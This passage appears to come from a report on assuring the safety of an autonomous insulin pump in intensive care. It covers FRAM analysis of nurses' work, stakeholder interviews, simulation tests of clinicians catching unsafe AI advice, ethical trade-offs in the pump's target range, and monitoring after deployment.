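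Hollnagel and colleagues go further and say that constraining people's variability will inevitably be counterproductive. This contradicts the STPA method described in the previous section, and they class STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, as Safety-I. Put so strongly, the claim is wrong. The intensive care unit that worked with the SAM project buys its insulin infusions ready-made, so nurses no longer mix them on the ward. This saves time and removes variation in strength, and it is hard to think of a patient who would benefit from that variation. Hollnagel and colleagues themselves recommend combining Safety-I with their own approach. A more defensible version of their view is that designers should find out what a variation is for before they remove it.

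### How FRAM describes work

The school's best-known method is FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method. Hollnagel introduced it in 2004 as a model of accidents and reworked it by 2012 to cover good outcomes as well as bad. It has four principles:

- **Equivalence of success and failure.** Both come from the same everyday adjustments.
- **Approximate adjustment.** People fit their work to the situation with limited time and information, so some variability is inevitable and necessary.
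- **Emergence.** Outcomes arise from many linked activities, as in any complex adaptive system.
- **Functional resonance.** Variations in several functions can reinforce or dampen one another, so small changes may have large effects.

An analyst describes a system by its functions, meaning the activities that people and machines carry out, and gives each function up to six aspects. Vollam, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities to Improve Nutrition for Patients in Hospital After Discharge*, define the aspects for tube feeding. For the function "start the insulin infusion", they might be:

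| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Starts the function | The doctor's order |
| Precondition | Must hold before the function can start | A working line into a vein |
| Resource | Needed to carry out the function | A nurse, a pump and a syringe of insulin |
| Control | Monitors or regulates the function | The insulin protocol and a second nurse's check |
| Time | Deadlines and time pressure | How fast blood sugar is rising |
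| Output | The result | Insulin running at the ordered rate |

The output of one function becomes an aspect of another, and these links turn a list of functions into a model. A running insulin infusion, for example, is the input to "monitor blood sugar". The analyst asks how each output varies in timing (early, late or never) and in precision, and follows the effects along the links. Staffing, training and computer systems are usually background functions, which lie outside the process but affect much of it.

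### A small model of starting insulin

Suppose a patient's blood sugar jumps at night while the only doctor on the unit is putting a line into the patient in the next bed. The doctor tells the nurse to start insulin and writes the order afterwards. The insulin pump is ordinary, and the figures below are invented.

| Function | Who does it | An ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|
| Order the insulin | Doctor | The order is spoken and leaves out the starting rate |
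| Start the infusion | Nurse | The nurse starts it before there is a written order |
| Check the infusion | Second nurse | The check comes after the infusion has started |
| Write up the order | Doctor | The entry is more than half an hour late |
| Treat other patients | Everyone | The night is busier than usual |

The doctor wants a low rate, because the patient is about to go for a scan and the feed will stop, but the spoken order doesn't include a rate. The nurse doesn't know about the scan and starts at the usual rate. If the second nurse had checked first, the two nurses would probably have asked about the rate. If the doctor had written the order within a few minutes, the entry would have corrected the mistake. The patient is in danger only when the spoken order is vague and both the check and the written entry are late.

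Suppose these three variations occur on 1 in 5, 1 in 4 and 1 in 10 occasions. If they were unrelated, they would coincide on 1 occasion in 200. But they share a cause, because a busy night makes the doctor brief, the second nurse unavailable and the paperwork late. If each happens half the time on such nights, and they are otherwise independent, they coincide on 1 in 8 of those occasions, which is 25 times as often. An analyst who assessed each variation separately would have judged all three harmless.

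On the same busy night, these habits may also get insulin to another patient forty minutes sooner, so banning spoken orders would be a crude fix. The unit could instead have the nurse repeat the order back, including the rate, which takes a few seconds and interrupts the combination at its first step.

### What the SAM project found on the ward

In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) applied the method to the SAM project's partner unit. They met roughly once a month from September 2018 to May 2019, walked through the process twice and had the clinicians demonstrate the pumps and computer systems. Two human factors specialists led the analysis, and an intensive care nurse, a pharmacist and an anaesthetist supplied the clinical knowledge. All five co-wrote the paper.

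The team looked for contradictions, meaning places where staff face demands that they cannot all meet. They deliberately left out the usual failure modes, such as doing the right thing to the wrong object, and avoided sorting variations into good and bad. The model had 38 functions in seven areas, and variability was highest in ordering, giving and double-checking drugs.

| Contradiction | What staff do |
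|---|---|
| A drug is urgent, but the doctor is too busy to write | The doctor gives a spoken order and writes it up later |
| An infusion is running out, but nobody has renewed the order | The nurse continues it and asks the doctor afterwards |
| A patient needs more drugs than the lines can carry | The nurse gives short or critical infusions first, or runs some faster than normal |
| The only line for an urgent drug is in poor condition | The nurse may use it anyway and accept a risk of infection |
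| A second nurse should check each infusion, but nurses should also stay with their own patients | The check may be brief, late or missing |

Furniss and colleagues conclude that nurses' own judgement of risk largely determines what kind of check takes place. For a high-risk drug, two nurses should hear a spoken order. A nurse who feels uneasy, perhaps because a colleague is new or the patient is very ill, will ask for a more thorough check or insist on giving one. When an experienced nurse is giving a low-risk drug, the check may be little more than a glance. No written procedure would show a pump designer how nurses vary these checks.

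### A pump that accepts only electronic orders

A designer working from the written procedure might build a pump that will not start without an electronic prescription. Furniss and colleagues warn that this requirement could be disastrous in urgent cases.

In the example above, the nurse could wait for the doctor to finish the procedure on another patient, or interrupt it. The nurse could also fetch an old manual pump, inject the insulin by hand or enter the order under the doctor's login. All three workarounds get the patient treated, but the first two deliver insulin that the autonomous pump has no data on, and the third puts a false entry in the record. The rule would prevent late paperwork, which is a frequent but small fault, and create a rarer and more serious one, much as Cook predicts.

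Insulin is not the best case for this argument, because a patient with high blood sugar can generally wait 25 minutes for a doctor to finish. Some insulin orders are more urgent, because doctors also give it with glucose to lower dangerously high potassium, which can stop the heart. The larger worry is that a hospital would probably want one ordering rule for all its pumps, and a patient who needs adrenaline may not survive a 25-minute wait.

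The manual override in the SAM guidance, with its reminders to the doctor, would avoid that wait. At present, a nurse who takes a spoken order must also remember that a written one has to follow, and chase the doctor for it. In FRAM terms, the reminders would shift part of that job to the system. The system could do more if the nurse entered the drug, the dose and the doctor's name at the bedside, because the unsigned order would then be available straight away to the pump and to everyone else.

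People would adapt to the override too. A doctor with six reminders may sign all the orders at the end of the shift without reading them. Nurses may begin to use the override whenever an order is slow, not just for urgent infusions, and most infusions could then start without a prescription check. The override should bypass as few checks as possible. The pump can still scan the patient's wristband and the strength of the syringe, since neither check depends on a written order.

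### Adjustments outside the unit

Some of the variation that reaches the pump begins elsewhere in the hospital. Vollam and colleagues used FRAM to study tube feeding at three British hospitals, on the wards that patients move to after intensive care. Once a nurse has placed a feeding tube, local rules require an X-ray to show that it is in the stomach. A doctor has to order the X-ray, a radiographer has to take it, and a report has to be added to the record and read by a doctor. Each step happens only when someone has time for it. After any break in feeding, a nurse must test the tube's position again, and if the result is unclear, the patient needs another X-ray.

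If intensive care units follow similar rules, a feed that stops for a scan may restart after half an hour or after many hours. A pump programmed for feeding to resume on schedule could raise the insulin before the feed restarts. Confirming that the feed is running before each increase would prevent this, but designers working only from the insulin protocol would be unlikely to foresee the delay, because a safety check on something else causes it.

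In *A new approach to identifying safety measures across transfers of care*, Leon, Crowley and colleagues (2025) tracked insulin as people with type 2 diabetes went into hospital and home again. Over 17 months they studied documents, spent 85 hours observing in a large teaching hospital and interviewed 20 people. Their model has 59 functions, and they identified 21 where variation mattered most.

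One of the 21 was arranging for patients to manage their own insulin in hospital. Staff are supposed to assess the patient, obtain written consent and supply the equipment. When staff don't complete these steps, some patients inject themselves informally and the record may be wrong. Most intensive care patients are too ill to do that, but a patient who arrives from a ward may already have taken an unrecorded dose. The pump's first decision could be wrong even if everyone in the unit had followed procedure.

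### Requirements that leave room to adjust

FRAM studies tend to end with advice to support staff, which an engineer cannot build or test as it stands. The advice can often be turned into requirements, and some of these bind the hospital instead of the machine. For the insulin pump, they might include:

| What staff need | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An override | A nurse shall be able to start insulin on a spoken order within one minute, inside the pump's programmed limits | Time nurses in a simulated emergency |
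| Awareness | The display shall show the last rate change, the reason for it and whether the pump is assuming that the feed is running | Ask a nurse from another bed to report all three within ten seconds |
| Room for judgement | A nurse shall be able to block an increase for 30 minutes without taking over the whole task | Test the function on a bench, then in simulation |
| Slack | The unit shall keep one spare manual pump for every four autonomous ones | Count them on random shifts |

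Slack is the hardest of these to protect because spare equipment and unhurried nurses look like waste to anyone trying to cut costs. A hospital might buy autonomous pumps to save nursing time and then reduce the number of nurses, leaving nobody free to take over when a pump hands back control. Writing the assumed number of nurses into the operational domain model, as suggested earlier for alarms, would help prevent this.

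*Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* (McMillan, 2026) makes similar recommendations for a British veterinary hospital. The hospital's written procedures described giving a drug by infusion as seven tasks, but McMillan's model, based on 45 survey responses, had more than 40 functions. Staff in anaesthesia and emergencies tended to favour speed, while those on wards and in intensive care tended to favour thoroughness. McMillan therefore proposed different tools for different areas, such as a single-sheet dose calculator for emergencies, and some standardisation of labels and handovers.

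### Slow, local and dependent on the analyst

McMillan, who had no formal training in FRAM, took about 40 hours to build and analyse the model after collecting the data. McMillan judged the result messy and hard to follow, and found the accompanying tables more useful than the diagram. Nobody has validated the model's accuracy. Leon and colleagues also found FRAM lengthy, and know of few if any courses in England that teach it.

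Forty hours is not much for a device that may treat thousands of patients. A bigger difficulty is that two analysts might describe the same ward differently. Furniss and colleagues compared their model with one from a Turkish neonatal unit, which focused more on preparing drugs and less on spoken orders. They attributed such differences partly to the units and partly to the analysts, but could not separate the two. A simple test would be to have two teams model the same ward and compare the results.

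McMillan responds to the criticism that FRAM is local by saying that it is meant to describe local practice. That is enough for a hospital, but a manufacturer cannot design a pump around one unit's habits. The manufacturer could use FRAM in a few contrasting hospitals to learn which settings need to be adjustable, and each buyer could check its own practice before installation. Leon and colleagues likewise suggest using the method only for the pathways that would benefit most.

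Their study also shows a limit to learning from work that goes well. When they checked a draft of the model against ten incident reports, they found two functions they had missed, one of which was the authorisation district nurses need before giving insulin.

### Variation and error

In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) criticizes the basic idea. She argues that "goes right" is too vague for engineering, since it covers both patients enjoying their hospital meals and a hospital raising its profits by cutting staff, which may well make it less safe. She also calls Safety-I a caricature, because engineers and hospitals have always tried to prevent accidents, not just react to them.

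The meals example is a fair criticism of the slogan, but it applies less to Hollnagel and colleagues' definition, which refers to intended and acceptable outcomes under varying conditions. FRAM does not determine which outcomes are acceptable, so someone still has to decide.

Leveson's argument about success is harder to answer. A run of good outcomes shows only that a practice was safe in the conditions people happened to meet, and it tends to make them overconfident. Suppose nurses on a unit have started 200 infusions without waiting for the written order and harmed nobody. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 200, or 1.5%, which would be far too high for a unit that gives thousands of infusions a year. Studying the 200 successes would explain why nurses start early, but the unit would still need a hazard analysis to find out when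 starting early could kill a patient.

Some variation is plain error. A nurse who picks up the wrong syringe is not adapting to anything, and a designer should make that mistake as difficult as possible. Furniss and colleagues accept that such failures belong in a full analysis, but set them aside because they feared that analysts would otherwise condemn a brief double check before asking what it made possible elsewhere. That is a sensible way to begin, though whoever writes the pump's specification must eventually decide whether to allow the brief check.

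The two camps disagree less about what to build than their rhetoric suggests. Leveson writes that people usually vary their performance for very good reasons, and she wants systems that let them be flexible. She treats variability as a safety problem only when behaviour crosses a safe boundary, and she wants the design to keep patients safe even then. For the spoken order, the boundary might require the dose to stay within programmed limits and the doctor to sign within 30 minutes. The nurse can adapt freely within that boundary. Resilience engineers can help set a boundary that staff can accept, and hazard analysts can check that it is safe.

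There is still little evidence that designing this way reduces harm. The study by Furniss and colleagues included no interventions, McMillan has yet to test the recommendations, and the indicators that Leon and colleagues suggest, such as the number of insulin doses that staff document, are only candidates. Members of the school discuss this difficulty themselves, for example in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, De Vos and Sujan, 2022). Even thorough testing of an override would not settle whether 30 minutes is soon enough for a signature, and the nurse, the doctor and the patient's family may disagree about that.

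## Drawing requirements from staff, patients and other stakeholders

A 30-minute limit on unsigned orders affects people differently. The nurse has to chase the doctor for a signature, the doctor has to interrupt other work, and the patient receives a drug that nobody has yet confirmed in writing. One school of thought therefore holds that developers should draw requirements from the people a system will affect, and then test those requirements with them.

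The SAM guidance from the University of York describes interviews and simulation as particularly suitable for requirements on training and human-machine interaction, but not as enough on their own. That seems right, because a nurse can explain what makes a rate change alarming but can't be expected to know how the software will respond to a drifting sensor.

### What 26 people said about the pump

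Sujan and colleagues interviewed 26 people about the insulin pump scenario between May and November 2019: four former intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four people who worked in regulation or standards. The clinician who led the study at the hospital approached the patients and staff, and the chief investigator approached the others. The researchers wanted a varied group and did not try to keep interviewing until no new ideas came up.

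Each interview lasted 20 to 45 minutes and followed a topic guide. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts by content and then grouped the labels into themes. The five main themes largely follow the topic guide, so the findings lie in the answers more than in the headings:

- **Benefits, drawbacks and patient experience.** People in every group thought AI could reduce errors. All four patients valued the company of nurses. One nurse doubted that the pump would save much time, because nurses check pumps while they assess the patient and changing a rate takes seconds.
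- **Working with AI.** Staff worried about losing skills and relying too much on the pump. They wanted a manual override and feedback about what the pump was doing.
- **Safety assurance.** Several participants thought existing practice for medical devices was a good start, but software that keeps learning would need continuous monitoring or a lock on further learning.
- **Regulation.** One participant estimated that about 80% of current practice for medical devices would apply equally to AI. Developers wanted to agree with regulators in advance which changes would need new approval.
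- **Incidents.** Automatic logs would help investigators, but some participants expected clinicians to get the blame. A nurse asked whether "the pump didn't tell me" would be an adequate answer at an inquest.

The most useful answer for an engineer came from a staff member who worked in education. Suppose the pump is giving insulin at 4 ml an hour, and after 15 minutes the patient's blood sugar is still 25, with no sign of falling. Does the pump go up to 6, then 8, then 12, and when does it detect that something else is wrong? Setting a maximum flow rate isn't enough, because the insulin may be leaking into the bed from a loose connection. An engineer could turn this question into a new requirement: if blood sugar has not fallen 30 minutes after an increase, the pump shall prompt the nurse to check the line before raising the rate again.

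### Turning two answers into tests

The York guidance addresses the worry about skills by requiring that clinicians receive training and practice so that they can take over. To make this testable, a hospital could require every nurse who supervises the pump to be able to resume manual insulin treatment within ten minutes of a handover. In a simulation, the pump would stop, and the nurse would measure the mannequin's blood sugar, work out the rate from the protocol and restart the infusion. The hospital would need to test nurses before the pumps arrive and again every six months, because a single session with a prototype can't show whether skills will fade.

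The second requirement, that clinicians know what the AI is doing, is easier to test early. Preston and colleagues describe an air traffic control project that used "Wizard of Oz" prototyping, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. For the pump, nurses could use a realistic display while an experimenter in the next room chose the insulin rates. The developers could then find out, before writing the dosing software, whether nurses notice a bad decision.

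Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, ran a similar test with 38 doctors. Each doctor treated six simulated sepsis patients, choosing doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing advice on a screen. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made it dangerous in two of the six cases. They asked the doctors whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the advice. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% including cases where they asked for a senior opinion, and 29% of the safe doses.

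Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the doctors. These doctors looked more at unsafe advice than at safe advice, but no more at the explanations for it. Only asking doctors whether they wanted explanations would not have revealed this.

A pass criterion for the pump could require nurses to stop an unsafe insulin rate within two minutes in at least 90% of cases, and to stop a safe rate in no more than 10%. Without the limit on stopping safe rates, a nurse who stopped everything would pass. To be 95% confident that nurses meet the 90% requirement, the developers could test 29 nurses with one unsafe case each, and all 29 would have to succeed (0.9²⁹ is just under 5%). If the plan allowed one failure, they would need 46 nurses. The same numbers apply to the safe cases.

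The doctors' results would have failed both parts, even though the unsafe doses were extreme and, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge, may have been easier to catch for that reason. The pump test should include subtler errors, such as a rate that would be correct if the patient were still being fed.

Simulation can also reveal extra work that an AI tool creates for staff. Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, gave 12 specialists a chatbot to help them treat a simulated child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. On a scale from −3 to +3, the specialists rated it +1.4 for novelty and −1.2 for efficiency. It could recite the guidelines, but they had to supply it with data and filter its long answers during an emergency. The chatbot used GPT-4, an old model, so the scores are weak evidence about current AI. Simulation is still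 useful, because the specialists might well have welcomed the chatbot if they had only heard it described.

### The rest of the work system

A nurse can pass these tests in a simulation suite and still struggle on the ward. Preston and colleagues therefore call for human-centred assurance, meaning evidence that people, technology and the rest of the work system interact safely. They found that many developers call a project human-centred simply because the technology affects people.

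*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* reports that Danish researchers found that AI recognised cardiac arrests in emergency calls better than human operators did, but operators who used the AI did not improve significantly. The reason is unknown. The operators may have lost confidence in the AI because it raised too many false alarms, or they may already have been too good to improve much.

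The Welsh ambulance project that Preston and colleagues single out studied its work system with SEIPS (Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety), a model with six elements. Applied to the pump, they might raise these questions:

| Element | Question for the pump |
|---|---|
| People | Can an agency nurse supervise it on a first shift? |
| Tasks | What else does a nurse do while adjusting a pump by hand? |
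| Tools and technology | Which other devices share the patient's lines and data? |
| Organisation | Will managers give each nurse more patients? |
| Physical environment | Can a nurse read the display from the next bed? |
| External environment | Who must approve a software update? |

The model is useful for tracing how a change in one element affects another. The pump takes over the small task of adjusting the rate, so the nurse has one less reason to be at the bedside. If managers then give that nurse another patient, the first patient is observed less and has less company. The hospital could respond by requiring a nurse to assess every patient on the pump at least once an hour, whether or not the pump has issued an alert. SEIPS doesn't provide a way to decide how much evidence is enough, and Preston and colleagues have not yet built the assurance framework that would.

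### Why data cannot settle what is safe enough

The SACE process described earlier assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) explains why more measurement may not produce that definition. It distinguishes normative uncertainty, where data can help developers learn something they don't yet know about the setting, from normative indeterminacy, where the people concerned have no agreed standard for developers to discover.

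Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of parity from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par when they matter to a similar degree but differ so much in kind that neither is better, nor are they equal. A slight improvement to one of two equal options would settle the choice, but it often would not settle a choice between a brain injury and a serious infection. Chang wrote about one person choosing, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political.

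*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes such choices in the safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. There, the claim that a system is sufficiently safe supports a wider ethical argument based on four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, respecting human autonomy, and justice. The justice part of the argument must defend the trade-offs among the other three principles. It must also show that benefits and remaining risks are distributed fairly among everyone affected, that no group bears risk without benefit, and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.

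In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) consider the use of a system ethically acceptable if no affected stakeholder could reasonably object to it. They want those stakeholders to help write and check the ethics argument for each system. Their worked example is an imaginary robotaxi service. Habli and colleagues concede that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements.

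### Tighter control or fewer dangerous lows

The pump's target range is a choice of this kind. A lower target might prevent infections, which high blood sugar can encourage, but it leaves less room for error before blood sugar drops dangerously low. Suppose a trial produced these results for every 1,000 patients (the figures are invented):

| Outcome | Looser target | Tighter target |
|---|---|---|
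| Serious infections | 60 | 40 |
| Dangerous lows | 5 | 15 |

The tighter target prevents 20 infections and causes 10 more lows, so it is the better choice only for people who think a low is less than twice as bad as an infection. A trial can estimate these numbers, but it can't determine how bad a low is compared with an infection. If a trial showed that tighter control has no benefit, that comparison would not be needed.

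The totals also hide who bears each risk. Insulin lasts longer in patients with failing kidneys, so suppose the effects of the tighter target divide like this:

| Patients | Infections prevented | Extra lows |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with failing kidneys | 2 | 8 |
| 800 others | 18 | 2 |

If everybody had the same tight target, the first group would suffer 80% of the extra lows and receive 10% of the benefit. Those patients could reasonably object. If the pump used the looser target for them and the tighter one for the others, it would prevent 18 infections and cause two extra lows. That is worthwhile unless a low is more than nine times as bad as an infection, which some people may think is true of a low that causes brain damage.

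Staff and managers also have a stake. Nurses would have to treat the lows and might be blamed for them, while the hospital could save money on infections without bearing any of the physical risk.

### Small samples, imagined systems and missing power

Four patients are too few to reveal everything that matters to patients. If one patient in five has a particular concern, there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that none of the four has it. The staff sample has gaps too. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a systematic review, lists four nurses and two pharmacists among the 26 participants, but only one doctor in training or practice, an anaesthetic trainee.

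Sujan and colleagues can fairly reply that they wanted to describe a range of views, not measure how common each one is. A single nurse's question about an inquest is enough reason to include accountability among the concerns. Other studies can show which concerns are local. Nurses in *Technology use in pediatric cardiovascular surgery intensive care nursing* also stressed training and warned of over-reliance. But *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study across 24 countries, includes a doctor from a poorer country who was caring for ten to twelve patients. The doctor thought AI was necessary because nobody could follow all their data. Nurses in the SAM hospital often spend a whole shift with one patient. The pump might do more good where staff are scarcer, but hourly assessments would be harder to maintain there.

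No one in the SAM interviews had used an autonomous insulin pump, so their answers were partly guesses. In the University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?*, the intensive care consultant Tom Lawton describes regularly trying an automated system that weans patients off ventilators. He has never left it running for more than four hours, because sooner or later it does something he doesn't understand. He could hardly have predicted that in an interview before using it. Prototypes help, but an hour-long session can't reproduce trust that grows over months. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, warn that systems often break down because of mistaken assumptions about how people will interact with them, and propose reassessing that interaction over time.

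People's stated needs also conflict. Staff want to know what the pump is doing, but Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that an intensive care professional can face over 1,000 alarms in a shift. Designers can resolve some of this conflict, for instance by having the pump show routine changes silently and sound an alarm only when the nurse must act. *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Hughes, Jia and Sujan, 2026) identifies 330 published principles for explaining AI to its users, which developers can draw on.

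Where design can't resolve disagreements, Dobbe and colleagues recommend settling in advance only those that would stop the system from working, and leaving the rest to the people affected. The hospital would have to agree on a target range before using the pump, but each unit could choose how much detail its displays show.

The hardest problem is that stakeholders can be consulted without having any power over the decision. Lawton describes developers who meet clinicians, circulate minutes, go away for six months and return with something useless because of a small medical misunderstanding. He credits the York programme with avoiding this through constant calls and messages. But frequent contact doesn't help when a developer understands an objection and overrules it. Patients may not object at all. One of the four patients in the SAM study thought many people would accept whatever the NHS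 told them was okay.

The test that Porter and colleagues propose gives stakeholders some influence, but the organisation that wants the system approved will often decide which objections are reasonable. Habli and colleagues also allow representatives, such as regulators, to accept a trade-off on behalf of the people affected, which weakens the test further.

Dobbe and colleagues want people to have both "exit", the ability to leave a system, and "voice", the ability to change it. They also want developers to remain open to not building the system at all. Lawton can exit by switching the ventilator system off, but a sedated patient has no exit from the pump. Voice therefore matters more for the pump, and other people will have to exercise it on the patient's behalf. A hospital could let a panel of nurses, former patients and relatives block a target range. The hospital could also publish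 its reasons whenever it rejected any other objection, and consult the panel again each time a software update changed the range.

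## Revising the specification after deployment

A panel of nurses and former patients can approve a target range only on the evidence available at the time, and some of that evidence will prove wrong. Supporters of through-life assurance, the practice of checking and revising a safety case for as long as the system is in use, therefore extend Leveson's advice about monitoring assumptions to the whole specification. When an assumption fails, someone has to change the specification, the pump or how the ward operates.

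A safety argument for an automated car that was sound before deployment may not stay sound, because both the car's software and its surroundings change. Burton and McDermid (2023) make this case in *Closing the gaps*. SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems (v2.0)* (2026) addresses the same problem for complex systems in general.

### Controls before and after deployment

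The Safer Complex Systems framework, which McDermid and colleagues developed, sorts safety controls by when they act. Design-time controls reduce complexity or its effects before a system enters service. Operation-time controls act while the system is running, and make it less likely that the remaining complexity will cause a failure of the whole. The framework also has three layers: the machine and the people who work with it, the organisations that manage it, and the laws, standards and regulators that govern it. For the pump, the controls might include:

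| Layer | Design time | Operation time |
|---|---|---|
| Task and technical | Engineers analyse hazards and add a second sensor | The pump alerts the nurse when the sensors disagree, and nurses rehearse taking over |
| Management | The hospital decides who must approve a change | Managers track late record entries and keep manual pumps ready |
| Governance | Standards bodies agree what evidence a manufacturer must supply | A regulator uses an incident at one hospital to warn the others |

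McDermid and colleagues give operation-time controls more weight in complex systems than in traditional ones, because some behaviour emerges only in use. If nobody designed the system as a whole, operation-time controls are the only ones available. An intensive care bed is partly such a system, because devices from several manufacturers may work together in a combination that no engineer planned.

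McDermid and colleagues illustrate the framework with the shortage of protective equipment early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Hospitals had emergency supply contracts, but some overseas suppliers put their own countries first. Universities donated equipment, factories switched production and volunteers made scrubs. They call the design-time controls "largely ineffective" and the operation-time controls "largely improvised". A hospital has less room to improvise with a pump, because it can't compare dosing before and after an update unless the manufacturer built the pump to log its decisions.

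### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the AI runs on live patient data but clinicians don't see its output, so it can't affect care. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts obstructed kidneys in infants. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 in the trial, no better than chance. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstruction and the image format had shifted. After they corrected for this, its AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

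According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, silent running can show how accurate a model is on incoming cases, how quickly it responds and whether it can read the hospital's data. It can't show directly whether staff will save time.

A silent trial would reveal less about the pump than about an image reader, because insulin changes the patient, while an AI's reading of an X-ray doesn't change the X-ray. Suppose the pump would raise the rate to 4 units an hour and the nurse leaves it at 2. The patient's blood sugar then reflects the nurse's rate, and the trial can't show what would have happened at 4 units. The developers could still test whether the pump correctly predicts blood sugar half an hour ahead at the nurse's rate, but they would learn nothing about how nurses respond to its alarms.

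"Passed a silent trial" can also mean very different things. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found huge variation in how researchers ran these trials and what they measured, with no clear guidelines.

### Staged introduction

After a silent trial, a hospital can introduce the system in steps. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic in the United States does this for imaging software. Its team first confirms that the right scans reach the algorithm and that the computers can handle the workload. Volunteer radiologists then try the software in their normal work. If the results are good, the team releases it to everyone, typically starting at one site.

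In the first stage, a nurse might approve every change to the pump's rate. In the second, the pump could change rates without approval during the day, and in the third, at night as well. Staging limits how many patients a frequent fault can affect, but it can't rule out a rare one. If 60 patients complete a stage without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 5%. The early stages may also look safer than later use, because volunteers tend to be interested in the system and people watch a new machine closely.

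### Monitoring the machine and its surroundings

The runtime monitor that SACE suggests takes its limits from hazards engineers have already identified. Burton and McDermid argue that if engineers could define every condition that calls for intervention, they could build the main system to handle them. A monitor therefore adds protection against surprises only if it uses a fundamentally different model.

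For the pump, such a monitor might check only whether blood sugar responds to insulin as expected, not the dosing logic. It could detect the effect of a leaking line or an unrecorded steroid, even if nobody had anticipated either, but it could not identify which was the cause. Burton and McDermid also warn that the monitor and a human supervisor could conflict, for instance if the monitor cuts the insulin just as the nurse raises it.

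Other checks test whether the inputs and patients still match the operational domain model. At the Mayo Clinic, the team gets an alert when a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside the range seen before. Simple limits like these catch sudden changes but can miss slow ones. Suppose the unit's patients need an average of 3 units of insulin an hour, and a new feeding formula raises this to 3.4. An alert set at 4 would never sound, but a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart that added up each week's excess over 3.2 and gave an alert at a total of 1 would do so after five weeks.

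*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that researchers have tried CUSUM charts on both the inputs and the performance of clinical AI, but few reports describe monitoring in routine use. These charts miss changes in what the data mean. If nurses start recording feeds half an hour late, the record will contain the same kinds of entries as before, and a chart of feeding rates will look normal. A gradual rise in patients' average age, however, might trigger an alert without affecting safety.

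### Seventeen algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms that its own staff developed, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The first entered use in 2019, but systematic monitoring began only in spring 2024.

The weekly count fell to zero for two algorithms. The first, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, stopped receiving scans because staff had changed the label on a type of scan and the routing software no longer recognised it. The second, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped receiving scans after a change in the hospital's computer systems. The team repaired the first algorithm and, because another model could do the second's job, retired the second.

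Counting runs is easy and worked well here because the two algorithms average about 30 runs a week. It would work less well for three other algorithms that average three or four. At an average of three runs a week, about one week in 20 would have no runs by chance alone.

A third algorithm outlines arteries in the neck and brain. When it failed, specialists had to do the work from scratch, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19. They reported the failures one at a time, and each looked like a separate problem. The team learned only in the 2024 annual review that most came from a new type of scanner that produced larger images and thinner slices. While it developed a new model, the team narrowed what this report calls the operational domain model by excluding images larger than 512 × 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 mm.

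The study shows that monitoring can find and fix such faults in a working hospital, but the counts measure only whether an algorithm ran, not whether its output was right. To check the output, the Mayo Clinic relies largely on the people who review it for all 17 algorithms, and no one would review each decision of an autonomous pump. Many hospitals also monitor less than the Mayo Clinic does. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for drift.

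### Incident review

Incident reports can explain why something went wrong, which a chart usually can't, but they are a poor way to count harm because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* gives this underreporting as a reason not to rely on incident reports when software clears X-rays that no radiologist will see. Hospitals normally audit radiology by looking for discrepancies between readings, which is impossible if no human has read the X-ray. The paper suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI has called normal.

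Problems can also go unreported because skilled staff work around them. Jabin (2026), in *Why digital health fails silently*, argues that workarounds let care continue while hiding the weakness that made them necessary, and that reports often describe the moment a workaround fails. If nurses learned to lower the pump's maximum rate before every scan, patients would be safe and nobody would report that the pump handles scans badly, but a new agency nurse might not know to lower the rate. Jabin bases the theory on incident narratives and doesn't estimate how common such cases are.

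### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A dynamic safety case connects these observations to the claims they support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes templates that link each claim to live measurements. Developers can also begin linking evidence to claims before full deployment. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the hospital used results from a silent phase to prepare its safety case.

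Burton and McDermid want operators to monitor the environment, the machine, the way people interact with it and the safety case. The safety case should define how far conditions can change before a claim stops holding, and which events trigger a review. After a review, the hospital could collect more evidence, have the pump modified or restrict where staff use it.

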